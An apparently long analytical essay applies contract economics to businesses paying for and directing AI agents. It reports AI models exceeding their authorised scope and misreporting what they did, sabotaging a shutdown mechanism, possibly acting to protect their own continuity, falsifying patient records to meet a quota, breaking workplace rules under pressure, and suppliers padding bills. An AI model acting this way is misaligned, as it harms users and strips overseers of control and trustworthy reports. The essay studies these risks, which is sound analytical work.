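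A single overall score would cause no distortion if it gave every quality its true worth. The difficulty is finding a measure that responds to everything that matters. They also argue that a single score can't solve the problem because one number captures only one dimension of quality, but the agent in their model already pursues a single weighted total.

Wang and Huang's second result is about agents that use many tools. Each tool may be misused, and so may each pair of tools, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 50 tools give 1,275. A team that adds five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of these with 10 tools but only 20 per cent with 50. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls like this if spending on evaluation grows too slowly. They also claim that distortion therefore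 gets worse, but that relies on a link their first result doesn't establish. Many of the extra pairs may also hardly matter.

Wang and Huang ran no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether the qualities its evaluation leaves out get worse. They also conjecture, without a complete proof, that a sufficiently capable agent will start making its own work harder to evaluate.

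### Staying within authority

In Simon's model of employment, limits on the employer's authority protect the worker from orders such as the overnight stocktake. With an AI agent, the shop is more likely to need limits on what the agent does without an order.

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September after internal tests. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI calls this a problem with "scope authorization". The model also sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, so a user couldn't rely on its account to find out whether it had exceeded its authority.

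GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's previous models at completing difficult tasks without help. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the need to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness".

An employee on a fixed wage usually has little reason to exceed her authority to finish a task. If the web manager needs a supplier's stock figures and her login fails, she gains little by borrowing a colleague's password, and she could lose her job. GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour is evidence against treating every AI agent as an obedient salaried worker. It is closer to that of a worker paid by the piece, because a developer can easily score whether an agent finished a task, but whether it should have asked first is harder to score because it depends on the circumstances.

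That doesn't show that a training score caused the problem. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. A more capable model might simply find more ways around an obstacle. A developer could test these explanations by training copies of one model with different rewards for finishing and comparing how often they exceed their authority.

Mint reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. These models differ in both capability and training, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations either.

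An agent that always asked for permission would waste much of the time it was supposed to save. Suppose each question takes £2 worth of the shop owner's time. If going ahead has a 1 per cent chance of causing £500 of damage, the expected loss is £5, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 50p, so it should carry on. A score that counts only finished tasks leaves out both the damage and the owner's time.

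The shop can also limit what the agent can do, much as employers restrict staff whose performance they can't measure. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes levels of authority that go from reading files, through drafting, sending messages and running code, to spending money, where a person must approve each action. Su says the software that controls the agent's tools must enforce these limits, because a limit stated only in the prompt depends on the agent obeying it. Software limits can also fail, as the gap in OpenAI's network restrictions showed.

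### Can an agent have something to lose?

Some AI agents now keep an account, a memory and a record of past work for months. Su argues that developers could give such an agent incentives like an employee's by making its computing budget, its authority and the survival of its identity depend on checked results. Su claims only that agents might act as if they valued these things, not that they have feelings.

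Suppose an agent acts as if it gained 6 units from each period of hard work and 10 from a period of slacking, but slacking ends the relationship. Hard work is then worthwhile, by Su's formula, if the agent values the next period at least 40 per cent as much as the present one. This resembles Raith's argument that employees obey because they want to keep a good job. The formula assumes that slacking always ends the relationship and hard work never does, although in Su's model even a hard-working agent can fail.

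Su's evidence that continuity matters is weak. In a simulation, the complete set of incentives raised the value produced per unit of computing cost from 7.09 with a fixed prompt to 16.67. Removing the reward for continuity lowered this result by only 0.1 per cent, which Su explains by saying that the other incentives were already strong enough. Even a larger effect wouldn't have shown that real models value their future, because Su had programmed the simulated agent to do so.

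Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models. In half the prompts, Su told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. In the standard set-up, the success rate was 86.7 per cent with these prompts and 90.0 per cent with neutral ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a second attempt at any failed task raised success to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost with neutral prompts. These better resources could have helped even if the models didn't respond to incentives. None of the trials tested whether an agent works better when it can keep its identity.

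If continuity did motivate agents, it could also make them harder to control. Su warns that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also makes termination a loss for it, so a capable agent might learn to protect itself. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. A shop that wants to be able to replace its agent at any time therefore has a reason not to make continued operation valuable to the agent.

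## How will businesses buy the work of AI agents?

An AI agent's supplier has something to lose even if the agent does not, so the way a business pays the supplier affects how well the agent serves the business. The supplier can charge for each employee who uses the agent, for the computing power it uses, for each job it completes, or for the results it achieves for the business.

Suppose each attempt at a job costs the supplier £2 in computing and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If the shop pays £3 for each attempt's computing, a finished job costs it £5 on average. The supplier would earn the same on average by charging £5 per finished job. Suppose the shop then sends harder jobs and the success rate falls to 30 per cent. If it pays for computing, a finished job now costs it £10 on average, and the supplier still makes £1 per attempt. If it pays per finished job, it still pays £5, and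 the supplier loses an average of 50p per attempt.

| The shop pays for | Who loses if the agent fails | Who pays if a job needs more computing | How the supplier can gain at the shop's expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user | Shop | Supplier | Use a cheaper model or limit heavy use |
| Tokens or computing time | Shop | Shop | Lengthen the work, overstate it or secretly use a cheaper model |
| Each completed task | Supplier, unless the fault appears later | Supplier | Do only what the test of completion requires, or avoid hard cases |
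| A business outcome | Mostly the supplier | Supplier | Take credit for results it didn't cause, or neglect whatever the measure omits |

A supplier that bears the risk of failure will charge for it. At a 30 per cent success rate, it needs at least £6.67 per finished job to cover its costs.

Charging per user let customers forecast their software bills from their hiring plans, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pushes SaaS Toward Usage-Based Pricing*. But if an agent lets the shop cut its support staff from ten to four, a supplier that charges per user loses 60 per cent of its revenue from the shop.

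Charging for computing protects suppliers that can't predict how long a job will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that even simple coding problems can use large numbers of tokens. Agents could roughly identify the expensive tasks beforehand, but not well enough to make upfront pricing easy. It concludes that charging for usage is likely to remain the most practical option for now. Building contractors prefer to have their costs reimbursed for much the same reason.

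### Can the shop trust the meter?

A model can split the same word into tokens in different ways. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider reports four. The customer sees the same word but pays twice as much.

If providers had to disclose the probability of each token, customers could more easily challenge implausible reports, but some overcharging could still go unnoticed. With a small Llama model, a simple method of overcharging raised the bill by up to 11.2 per cent under the loosest of three plausibility tests and by 0.28 per cent under the strictest. These figures show what a dishonest provider could gain, and aren't evidence that any provider cheats. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), by three of the same researchers, presents a test for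 an independent auditor. The test caught misreporting after fewer than about 70 outputs, with less than a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest provider.

Charging per character would remove the reason to misreport tokens, since "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider divides it into tokens. But the provider would still earn more from a longer answer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways for a provider to lengthen answers secretly. All five substantially increased the bill while leaving the answers about as useful. The paper also proposes that customers check for padding by lengthening the answer themselves with a similar method, which has less effect if the provider has already padded it.

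A provider can also charge for its best model and use a cheaper one. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, proposed paying according to an automatic evaluation of the output. Suppose the better model costs the supplier 4p more per job and passes the shop's test 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the cheaper one. If the shop pays t for each pass, the better model earns the supplier 0.2t more on average, so t must be at least 20p. In general, the payment must satisfy

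t ≥ (c_H − c_L)/(p_H − p_L)

where c_H and c_L are the costs of the better and cheaper models, and p_H and p_L are their pass rates.

If the jobs are easier and the pass rates are 95 and 90 per cent, t must be at least 80p. The shop has to pay more because the test barely distinguishes the models, and may do better to accept the cheaper one. Saig and colleagues also calculated higher payments for the easier of two sets of programming problems. The necessary payment rose by about 15 per cent when the buyer didn't know the supplier's exact costs.

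The shop might save money by checking only some of the work closely, as *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) suggests, but it needs a useful signal of when to do so. In one of the paper's datasets, 90 per cent of GPT-4o mini's answers passed a length test, as did 89 per cent of those from the more expensive GPT-4o, so a shop that checked only length couldn't tell which model had produced the answers.

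### What counts as a resolved case?

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 customer queries a month and pays £1 for each query the agent resolves. The contract counts a query as resolved if the customer doesn't reply within 72 hours. Running the agent costs the supplier £300 a month.

A helpful agent solves 600 cases and passes 400 to the shop's staff. A discouraging agent sends customers back through the same steps and hides the link to a human adviser. It solves only 450 cases, but another 350 customers give up, so the supplier can bill for 800. Suppose the damage to its reputation costs the supplier £120 a month. The supplier then makes £300 a month with the helpful agent and £380 with the discouraging one.

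If each solved case saves the shop £5 and each customer who gives up costs it £4 overall, the helpful agent leaves the shop £2,400 better off after the fee. The discouraging agent leaves it only £50 better off, although the recorded resolution rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

| Contract | Supplier's profit if the agent helps | Supplier's profit if the agent discourages customers |
|---|---|---|
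| £1 for each case with no reply in 72 hours | £300 | £380 |
| The same, with a check that detects 40% of the customers who gave up | £300 | £240 |
| The same, but with no fee if the customer returns within 30 days | £300 | £280 |
| 50p for each case with no reply in 72 hours, plus £300 a month | £300 | £280 |

The third row assumes that 100 of the 350 customers who gave up return within 30 days, perhaps by telephone, and that nobody with a solved case does. Each of the three changes makes the helpful agent more profitable, though none measures helpfulness perfectly. The lower rate works only because the supplier has a reputation to protect. Without the £120 loss, discouraging customers would still bring in an extra £100, and the shop would need a better measure.

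The reliability of verification also depends on who does it. Zendesk, a customer-service software company, introduced outcome pricing in August 2024 and charged $1.50 or more per automated resolution in 2025, according to IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents*. It was still promoting payment for verified resolutions at its 2026 conference, according to Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*. A separate AI model checks each resolution and excludes low-value exchanges from the bill, according to TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*. This should catch some false resolutions, but Zendesk owns the model and earns more if the checks are lenient. The shop could ask to examine a random sample of the conversations itself.

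Suppliers define a resolved case differently. TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* reports that HubSpot charges if the customer doesn't escalate the case to a human within 72 hours, while Zendesk waits for a 72-hour "quiet period" before charging. Pegasystems charges after a case closes. A customer who leaves the chat and phones the shop might count as resolved under one contract but not another.

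Prices are hard to compare for the same reason. Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* puts Intercom's price at 99 cents per resolution, on top of its charge per user, and Sierra's at about $1.50. A supplier with a higher price per resolution could still charge less overall. In the example, a supplier that charged £1.20 for each of 600 genuine resolutions would bill £720, while the discouraging agent would bill £800 at £1 per resolution.

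Decagon, another supplier, doesn't charge when its agent passes a case to a human. This makes a trial less risky for the shop, but gives Decagon a reason to keep cases that a person should handle. Making a supplier pay for its mistakes can instead lead it to hold back work it is unsure about. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) simulated a switch from token billing to payment for outcomes plus liability for damage. With the work produced in the same way, the switch cut wrong deliveries from 61.3 to 2.9, but also cut correct ones from 38.3 to 19.4, because the supplier delivered less of the work it was unsure about. The firm went from a large loss to a small profit, though the profit depended on how much each task was worth. The simulation applied different delivery rules to work that AI had already produced, so it doesn't show how real suppliers would respond.

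### How common is payment for outcomes?

Suppliers talk about outcome pricing more than they use it. The consultancy AlixPartners classified 65 software companies by who bears the risk that the product doesn't perform. The customer bore it at 53, the two sides shared it at 8, and the supplier bore it at 4. The count covers software in general and doesn't show how much customers spend under each kind of contract.

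In a Futurum Group (2026) survey of 830 IT decision-makers, 42.9 per cent preferred to pay for generative AI by usage and 27 per cent favoured paying for outcomes. One obstacle to paying for outcomes is deciding what to measure. In a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited by the consultancy BCG, 47 per cent of buyers struggled to define clear, measurable outcomes.

On 30 August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had "in recent months" begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as customer support. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) says the report rests on a single unnamed source. The offer fits a prediction in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) that, if a few suppliers dominate, only customers with enough market power will be able to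 negotiate outcome pricing. Small firms may want outcome pricing too. Futurum Group's *The Pricing Split* (2026) found small and very large companies moving towards it for AI, while midsized ones kept usage charges and add-on fees.

### Who caused the extra sales?

Salesforce negotiates some contracts that depend on how much its AI raises a customer's revenue or cuts its costs, according to PYMNTS. These measures are closer to what the customer wants than a count of resolved cases, but they are affected more by things other than the AI's work. The payments company Stripe warns that a sale may result from a marketing campaign, a change to the product or the season, so the buyer and seller need explicit rules for attributing it.

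Suppose the shop installs a sales agent in November and agrees to pay 10 per cent of any increase in monthly sales. Sales rise from £100,000 in October to £125,000 in December, so the shop owes £2,500. But it had shown the agent to only half its visitors, chosen at random. In December that half spent £64,000 and the other half spent £61,000. This suggests that the agent added £3,000, for which the shop would owe only £300, and that Christmas shopping accounted for most of the other £22,000.

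The random comparison protects the supplier too, because the agent may still be helping when total sales fall in January. But the shop loses about £3,000 in sales by not showing the agent to everyone. A small shop may also have too few customers to distinguish the agent's effect from chance.

Even a perfect comparison may not show who deserves the money. Suppose the agent raises sales only because the web manager rewrote the product pages, and the new pages raise sales only when the agent recommends them. Removing either would lose the whole £3,000, so each could claim all of it. Alchian and Demsetz's cargo loaders had the same problem. The shop and the supplier can't find the correct division by measuring, but they can agree on a division in advance.

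### Will agents move work out of firms?

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that some economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents make it far cheaper to find partners and agree on tailored terms. Coase argued that firms exist because markets are costly to use. If he was right, firms might shrink as those costs fall.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026) model this idea in *The Headless Firm*. A hundred specialised suppliers must maintain 4,950 connections if each connects separately to every other, but only 100 if they all use one shared standard. A firm could then buy small pieces of work from many suppliers and do little itself. This prediction depends on the cost of checking a job growing more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. Klein and Wieczorek expect this to happen mainly where knowledge changes quickly, standards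 are feasible and customers can switch systems cheaply. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for such arrangements, and their theory's predictions still need testing.

AI may also make it cheaper to manage work inside a firm. In the earlier example of a shop with six regular jobs, the owner managed three or four in-house and bought the rest. If AI halves only the cost of buying, she keeps one or two in-house. If it halves both costs, the split stays the same. If it mainly cuts the cost of managing, she brings more jobs in-house. Hadfield and Koh describe how this could favour large firms, which can use data from their agents' work to improve every copy and apply the same skills in several industries. They cite a model in which a few large firms abruptly replace many specialised ones as organisational costs fall, though it is also conjecture that AI will favour large firms.

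Transaction costs can remain even when AI agents do the bargaining. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market where AI agents trade work, each decision about a contract uses tokens. The payment for a single task didn't cover the tokens needed to arrange its contract, so the simulation groups tasks in batches of ten. This result depends on the prices chosen for the simulation.

How businesses buy work also depends on who is responsible for it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that a firm can easily buy a piece of work separately if it costs little to check and the supplier can take responsibility for it. An audit firm might buy software that extracts figures from invoices, but it would keep the evidence, review and sign-off together. This argument is again theoretical. It also explains why tasks stay together better than it explains why the customer keeps them in-house,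 since a shop can still hire an outside firm for the whole audit.

A customer has a stronger reason to keep control when the data and instructions are specific to its business. The shop's agent may work well only because it has a year of notes on awkward suppliers and unusual refunds. If the agent's supplier holds those notes, the shop is exposed to hold-up. In *Going Headless?* (2026), Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for a related problem, in which a company's rules end up scattered through prompts that nobody owns or tests. The shop can avoid both problems by keeping its own copies of the notes, rules and test cases, but someone on its staff has to maintain them.

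A firm can therefore buy more of its work in the market without giving up much control over it. If the shop pays for an agent by the token and tells it each morning what to do, it buys the work in a market but directs the agent much as it would an employee. Its wage bill may fall while its managers have as much to decide as before. When an agent has ongoing duties, paying by usage, like reimbursing a studio's hours, lets the firm give new instructions without renegotiating the price.

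### From the bill to the agent's objective

Su points out that a contract gives an AI agent an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. A price of £1 per resolution has no effect on software that has no information about it, but the supplier knows the price and can change the software.

Suppose the supplier tries small changes to its support agent and keeps any that produce more billable cases. One change moves the link to a human adviser a page further away and adds ten cases to the monthly bill. Twenty changes like this would raise the total from 600 to 800 and turn the helpful agent into the discouraging one, even though nobody decided to make it discouraging.

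Training can have the same effect. If the supplier trains the next version on conversations that ended in a billable resolution, 350 of the discouraging agent's 800 examples will come from customers who gave up. Forrester says Zendesk has yet to prove that its "resolution learning loop" is truly autonomous. If a system like this learns from the same verdicts that trigger payment, a lenient verifier will inflate the bill and train the agent to repeat its failures.

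The supplier could bill on one measure and train the agent on another. For example, it might charge when a customer has been quiet for 72 hours but train the agent on whether the problem was still fixed a month later. The shop could ask for this in the contract, but it would have trouble checking how the supplier had trained the agent.

The customer can also pass the measure it is billed on to its agent. A shop that pays by the token may tell its agent to keep its work short, and the agent may then stop checking orders before it issues refunds. If a check costs 2p in tokens and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a £5 mistake, each skipped check saves the shop 2p on its bill but loses it an average of 5p in refunds.

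## What objectives will businesses give to AI agents?

A shop that pays for its agents by the token still has to decide what to tell them to do. It could give an agent a list of jobs, ongoing duties or a number to increase. The models in earlier sections suggest when each makes sense. Most of those models are about pay, but a target in its instructions can influence an agent much as a bonus influences a worker.

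| If | The business will probably | Model behind the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The work is easy to describe and check | Assign bounded tasks, each with a test of completion | Bajari and Tadelis: a fixed agreement works well when few changes are likely |
| The work is hard to describe in advance but easy to correct | Assign standing duties and give instructions as needs arise | Simon: the right to choose later is worth more when needs are uncertain |
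| One measure captures nearly everything that matters | Set an open-ended target | Holmstrom and Milgrom, and Baker: strong incentives do harm through what the measure misses |
| Performance is hard to measure | Restrict what the agent can do | Holmstrom and Milgrom: restrictions can replace incentives |
| Results are measurable but supervision is scarce | Ask for an outcome and leave the means to the agent | Prendergast: rewarding results is better when directing and watching the work costs too much |

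The predictions assume that a business understands its own work. One job may also meet several of the conditions.

### One shop and three agents

Suppose the shop uses one agent for invoices, one for customer relations and one for advertising bids.

The invoice agent compares each bill with the order and the delivery note. It pays the bill if all three agree to within £5 and otherwise passes it to a bookkeeper. A bounded task suits this work because the owner can describe it in half a page and check the results against the bank statement. If she instead told the agent to minimise payments to suppliers, it could pay late or dispute correct bills.

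She can't describe the work of customer relations as fully in advance. When a courier strike delays deliveries, she tells the agent to offer free cancellations, and when the strike ends she withdraws the offer. Most mistakes are easy to correct, since she can follow a clumsy reply with an apology. But she can't easily measure goodwill, so she limits refunds to £30 and doesn't let the agent close anyone's account.

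Advertising comes closest to suiting an open-ended target. Suppose every £100 of sales leaves the shop £40 before it pays for advertising.

| Daily spending on advertising | Sales from advertising | Profit after advertising |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £600 | £140 |
| £200 | £1,000 | £200 |
| £300 | £1,200 | £180 |
| £400 | £1,300 | £120 |

An agent told to maximise sales would spend £400 on advertising, and one told to maximise sales per pound spent would spend £100. Only an agent told to maximise profit after advertising costs would spend £200.

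Even this target is safe mainly because the agent can do little. If it can only raise and lower bids, profit captures most of what its decisions affect. If it can also write the advertisements, it may promise next-day delivery that the shop can't provide, and customers will return their orders weeks later. The owner therefore has to choose the target and the permissions together, just as the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has to choose pay, ownership and freedom together.

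Her own time also matters. She can read all of the customer agent's replies if it sends 30 a day, but reading 3,000 at one a minute would take 50 hours. She could instead read 100 at random and judge the agent by how many customers return with the same problem within a month. If she had no such measure, her lack of time would be a reason to give the agent fewer duties.

### How much do businesses leave to their agents?

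Evidence on agents in use supports the prediction that businesses will give them bounded tasks, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of developers of 86 systems that organisations were using or piloting between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helped clinicians obtain insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Of the 60 systems with data on the number of steps, 68 per cent took at most ten before a person had to intervene, and 47 per cent took fewer than five.

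But teams told Pan and colleagues that they limited their agents' freedom to make them reliable. Of 31 systems with data on evaluation, 74 per cent relied on people to check the work, which suggests that much of it was hard to check automatically. Firms may have chosen small tasks because they didn't trust their agents with larger ones, and that reason would weaken as agents improved. The only one of the 20 agents that could explore freely worked in a sandbox, separated from live systems, and had to pass rigorous automated checks. The survey also drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, and today's agents are more capable than those of 2025.

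Coding agents provide better evidence about standing duties. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change. In a typical session, the user gave about four prompts, and Claude took about ten actions after each.

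This looks much like Simon's employer choosing the next job after learning more. It could also be a series of small tasks, because we can't tell from figures for separate sessions whether an agent has continuing responsibilities. The study also excludes sessions that ran without a user, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People who leave an agent alone presumably have to give it fuller instructions at the start.

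People also interrupt the agent for different reasons from those of Simon's employer, who gives new instructions because circumstances have changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Only 5 per cent were to change the requirements. These users seem more often to have been filling gaps in what they had already said.

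### Do permissions tighten where work is hard to measure?

Businesses restrict their agents. Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls, single actions such as running code or sending a message. About 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions seemed irreversible. One agent in Pan and colleagues' study had read-only access to live systems, so it investigated faults and wrote bug reports, and engineers made the repairs.

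These figures don't test the prediction, because businesses might restrict every agent equally. People were involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. That doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, because complex work may be easy to measure. Writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, counts as highly complex, but a developer can test the result automatically. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long jobs, and that experienced users may attempt harder work and trust the agent more. A better test would compare equally complex jobs that differ in how easily someone can check the result.

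In the same study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They had stopped approving each action and instead stepped in when they saw a problem.

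This supports only part of the prediction about scarce supervision. Experienced users give up step-by-step control, but many evidently still watch how the agent works. Some of the change may also come from users adjusting a default setting that requires approval. Most turns were also short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds, although the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

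Supervision may become scarcer as agents produce more. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which accepted code changes rose by 98 per cent and review time rose by 91 per cent. Organisations' overall delivery of software didn't improve. These figures don't establish that AI caused the longer review times, but a firm in this position has a strong reason to replace some code review with tests of whether the software works.

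### Goals with a finish line

Suppliers now sell features that let users ask an agent for an outcome. OpenAI made goal mode generally available in Codex, its coding agent, on 21 May 2026, according to gihyo.jp (2026). The user states a result, and the agent keeps working to achieve it, for days if necessary, until it succeeds.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a goal as a "completion contract". It advises users to state the result, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report back. Its example of a weak goal is "Improve performance". A stronger version is to answer at least 95 per cent of checkout requests within 120 milliseconds while the software still passes its correctness tests.

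The weak version is an open-ended target. The stronger one lets the agent choose the means but sets a stopping point. If the target is 120 milliseconds, the agent gains nothing by cutting the time to 60 and damaging something the tests miss, though it may still do such damage in getting to 120. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* likewise recommends the feature for work with a "verifiable stopping condition".

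Claude Code has a similar command. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a second, smaller model decides after each turn whether the agent has met the condition, and can also mark the condition as impossible. The second model runs no tests and reads only what the agent has shown in the conversation, so the user has to ask for proof that will appear there. Users can add a limit, such as 20 turns. Setting a goal gives the agent no new permissions, so a user can let it choose the means while still requiring approval for risky actions.

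For work that a program can't test, users can write a rubric, a list of what a good result contains. Anthropic's *Outcomes* describes a grader that compares the result with the rubric without seeing the reasoning of the agent that did the work. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives two examples from customers. Spiral, a writing tool, returns only drafts that its grader judges to meet its editorial principles and match the user's style. The company Wisedocs uses a grader to check its document reviews, which now run 50 per cent faster.

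These examples show that some customers pay for work on these terms, but a supplier chose them to promote its product. The guides show what customers can do, but not how many use goals or how many write vague ones despite the advice. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* doesn't report this either. It describes a demonstration in which an agent started from a detailed specification and worked for about 25 hours without interruption to build a design tool.

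### Who sets open-ended targets?

There is little direct evidence of businesses giving agents a number to increase without limit. Anthropic studied agents' tool calls and found a group of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, though it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. This example fits the prediction, since profit captures most of what a trader wants.

Researchers have put AI models in charge of a simulated vending-machine business (Andon Labs's Vending-Bench) and a real shop in Anthropic's office (Anthropic's Project Vend). A bank balance is a convenient score for comparing models, so a researcher's choice of it as a target is weak evidence that a firm would choose it too. A simulation that ends on a fixed date also gives an agent no reason to build goodwill that would only bring benefits after that date.

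Other tests have examined what agents do when they can't reach a target honestly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent must follow legal, ethical or safety rules while pursuing a measured result. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The model MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they appeared eligible.

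One version of each scenario ordered the agent to achieve the result, and the other only made clear that much depended on it. Of the 12 models tested, nine committed intentional violations in at least a quarter of their runs. The rates ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. The average rate across the models was about 33 per cent with the direct order and 29 per cent without it, so leaving out the order made little difference. The rate rose with newer models in four product families and fell in five, so newer models were not reliably safer.

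*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on ordinary bounded tasks in simulated workplaces. For example, a finance procedure required two signatures before a payment, and one was missing. In every test with a rule, the agent could finish the task only by breaking the rule. The researchers varied where the agent would find the rule and whether they pressured the agent to finish, by telling it not to stop until the work was done and sending automatic reminders if it stopped.

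| Where the agent found the rule | Broke the rule without pressure | Broke the rule under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rule before they broke it. In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Half of the violations that occurred only under pressure came before any reminder, so the instruction at the start was enough to cause them.

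These averages combine very different models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 per cent of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 per cent. A business can therefore reduce the risk considerably by its choice of model, though Lee and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights.

Neither test can show how often agents break rules in real businesses, because the researchers designed every scenario to create a conflict and the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* had nobody to ask. Li and colleagues say that their rates are not estimates of how often incidents happen in use. Comparisons within each test are more informative. With the same task and model, agents were much more likely to follow a rule when it was moved from a document to their instructions.

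The tests also show that bounded objectives, like open-ended ones, can put an agent under strong pressure to break rules if it has no acceptable way to fail. The clinical-trial agent had a fixed quota, and the finance agent had a single job to finish. The shop's owner should tell her invoice agent to pay the invoices that have both signatures and list the rest, not to "pay every invoice by Friday", which it may be unable to do without breaking a rule.

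### Writing the objective as a contract

Some researchers want businesses to state these terms formally. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days in late 2025. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition, and the bill came to $47,000.

The researchers propose a contract with seven parts: the inputs, the required output, the tools the agent may use, its budget, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the work. An agent that delegates can't give away more than it has. If it has 100,000 tokens and gives two helpers 60,000 and 30,000, it keeps 10,000. Most such agents exist only for one task, so threatening them with a later penalty would be pointless. Instead, the software stops an agent that exceeds its budget. In the researchers' experiments, contracts cut token use by 90 per cent in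 workflows that repeat a step many times.

Limits on spending are easier to write than a definition of good work. In Ye and Tan's framework, the agent succeeds if

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

where φᵢ is a condition, wᵢ is its weight, 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the agent meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the pass mark. Suppose the shop gives a weight of 0.5 to processing every invoice, 0.3 to correct totals and 0.2 to having both signatures, with a pass mark of 0.8. The agent can then pass while ignoring the signatures. The formal contract has recreated the multitask problem, even though it mentions every duty. The shop should make the signatures compulsory, preferably by having the payment software reject any invoice without them.

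Farrag makes a similar case for detailed software specifications, using Williamson's theory. A coding agent can produce different code from the same request, and the code has to fit one company's system, so a written specification may prevent expensive disagreements about what the code should do. Farrag concludes that the reliability of software built with AI is limited more by how carefully people specify it than by the models' ability. The evidence includes a review of 67 sources and a four-month pilot with three teams, though the pilot's figures are approximate and Farrag presents it only as an illustration.

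Bajari and Tadelis's model suggests that detailed specifications aren't always worthwhile. Suppose the owner needs two hours to specify a new returns page, which costs her £60 in time, while reviewing and correcting a draft takes ten minutes, or £5. If the agent's work costs almost nothing, the specification is worthwhile only if it saves more than 12 corrections. She would probably do better to correct drafts of the returns page, but she should write a detailed specification for a payment system, because one mistake could cost thousands before anyone noticed it.

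### What could upset the predictions?

Some developments would change which prediction applies without contradicting the theory. For example, if agents become able to finish longer jobs, a business can assign a whole warehouse system as one task, provided it can still describe and check the result. If it can't, a longer run gives the agent more time to do the wrong thing before someone corrects it.

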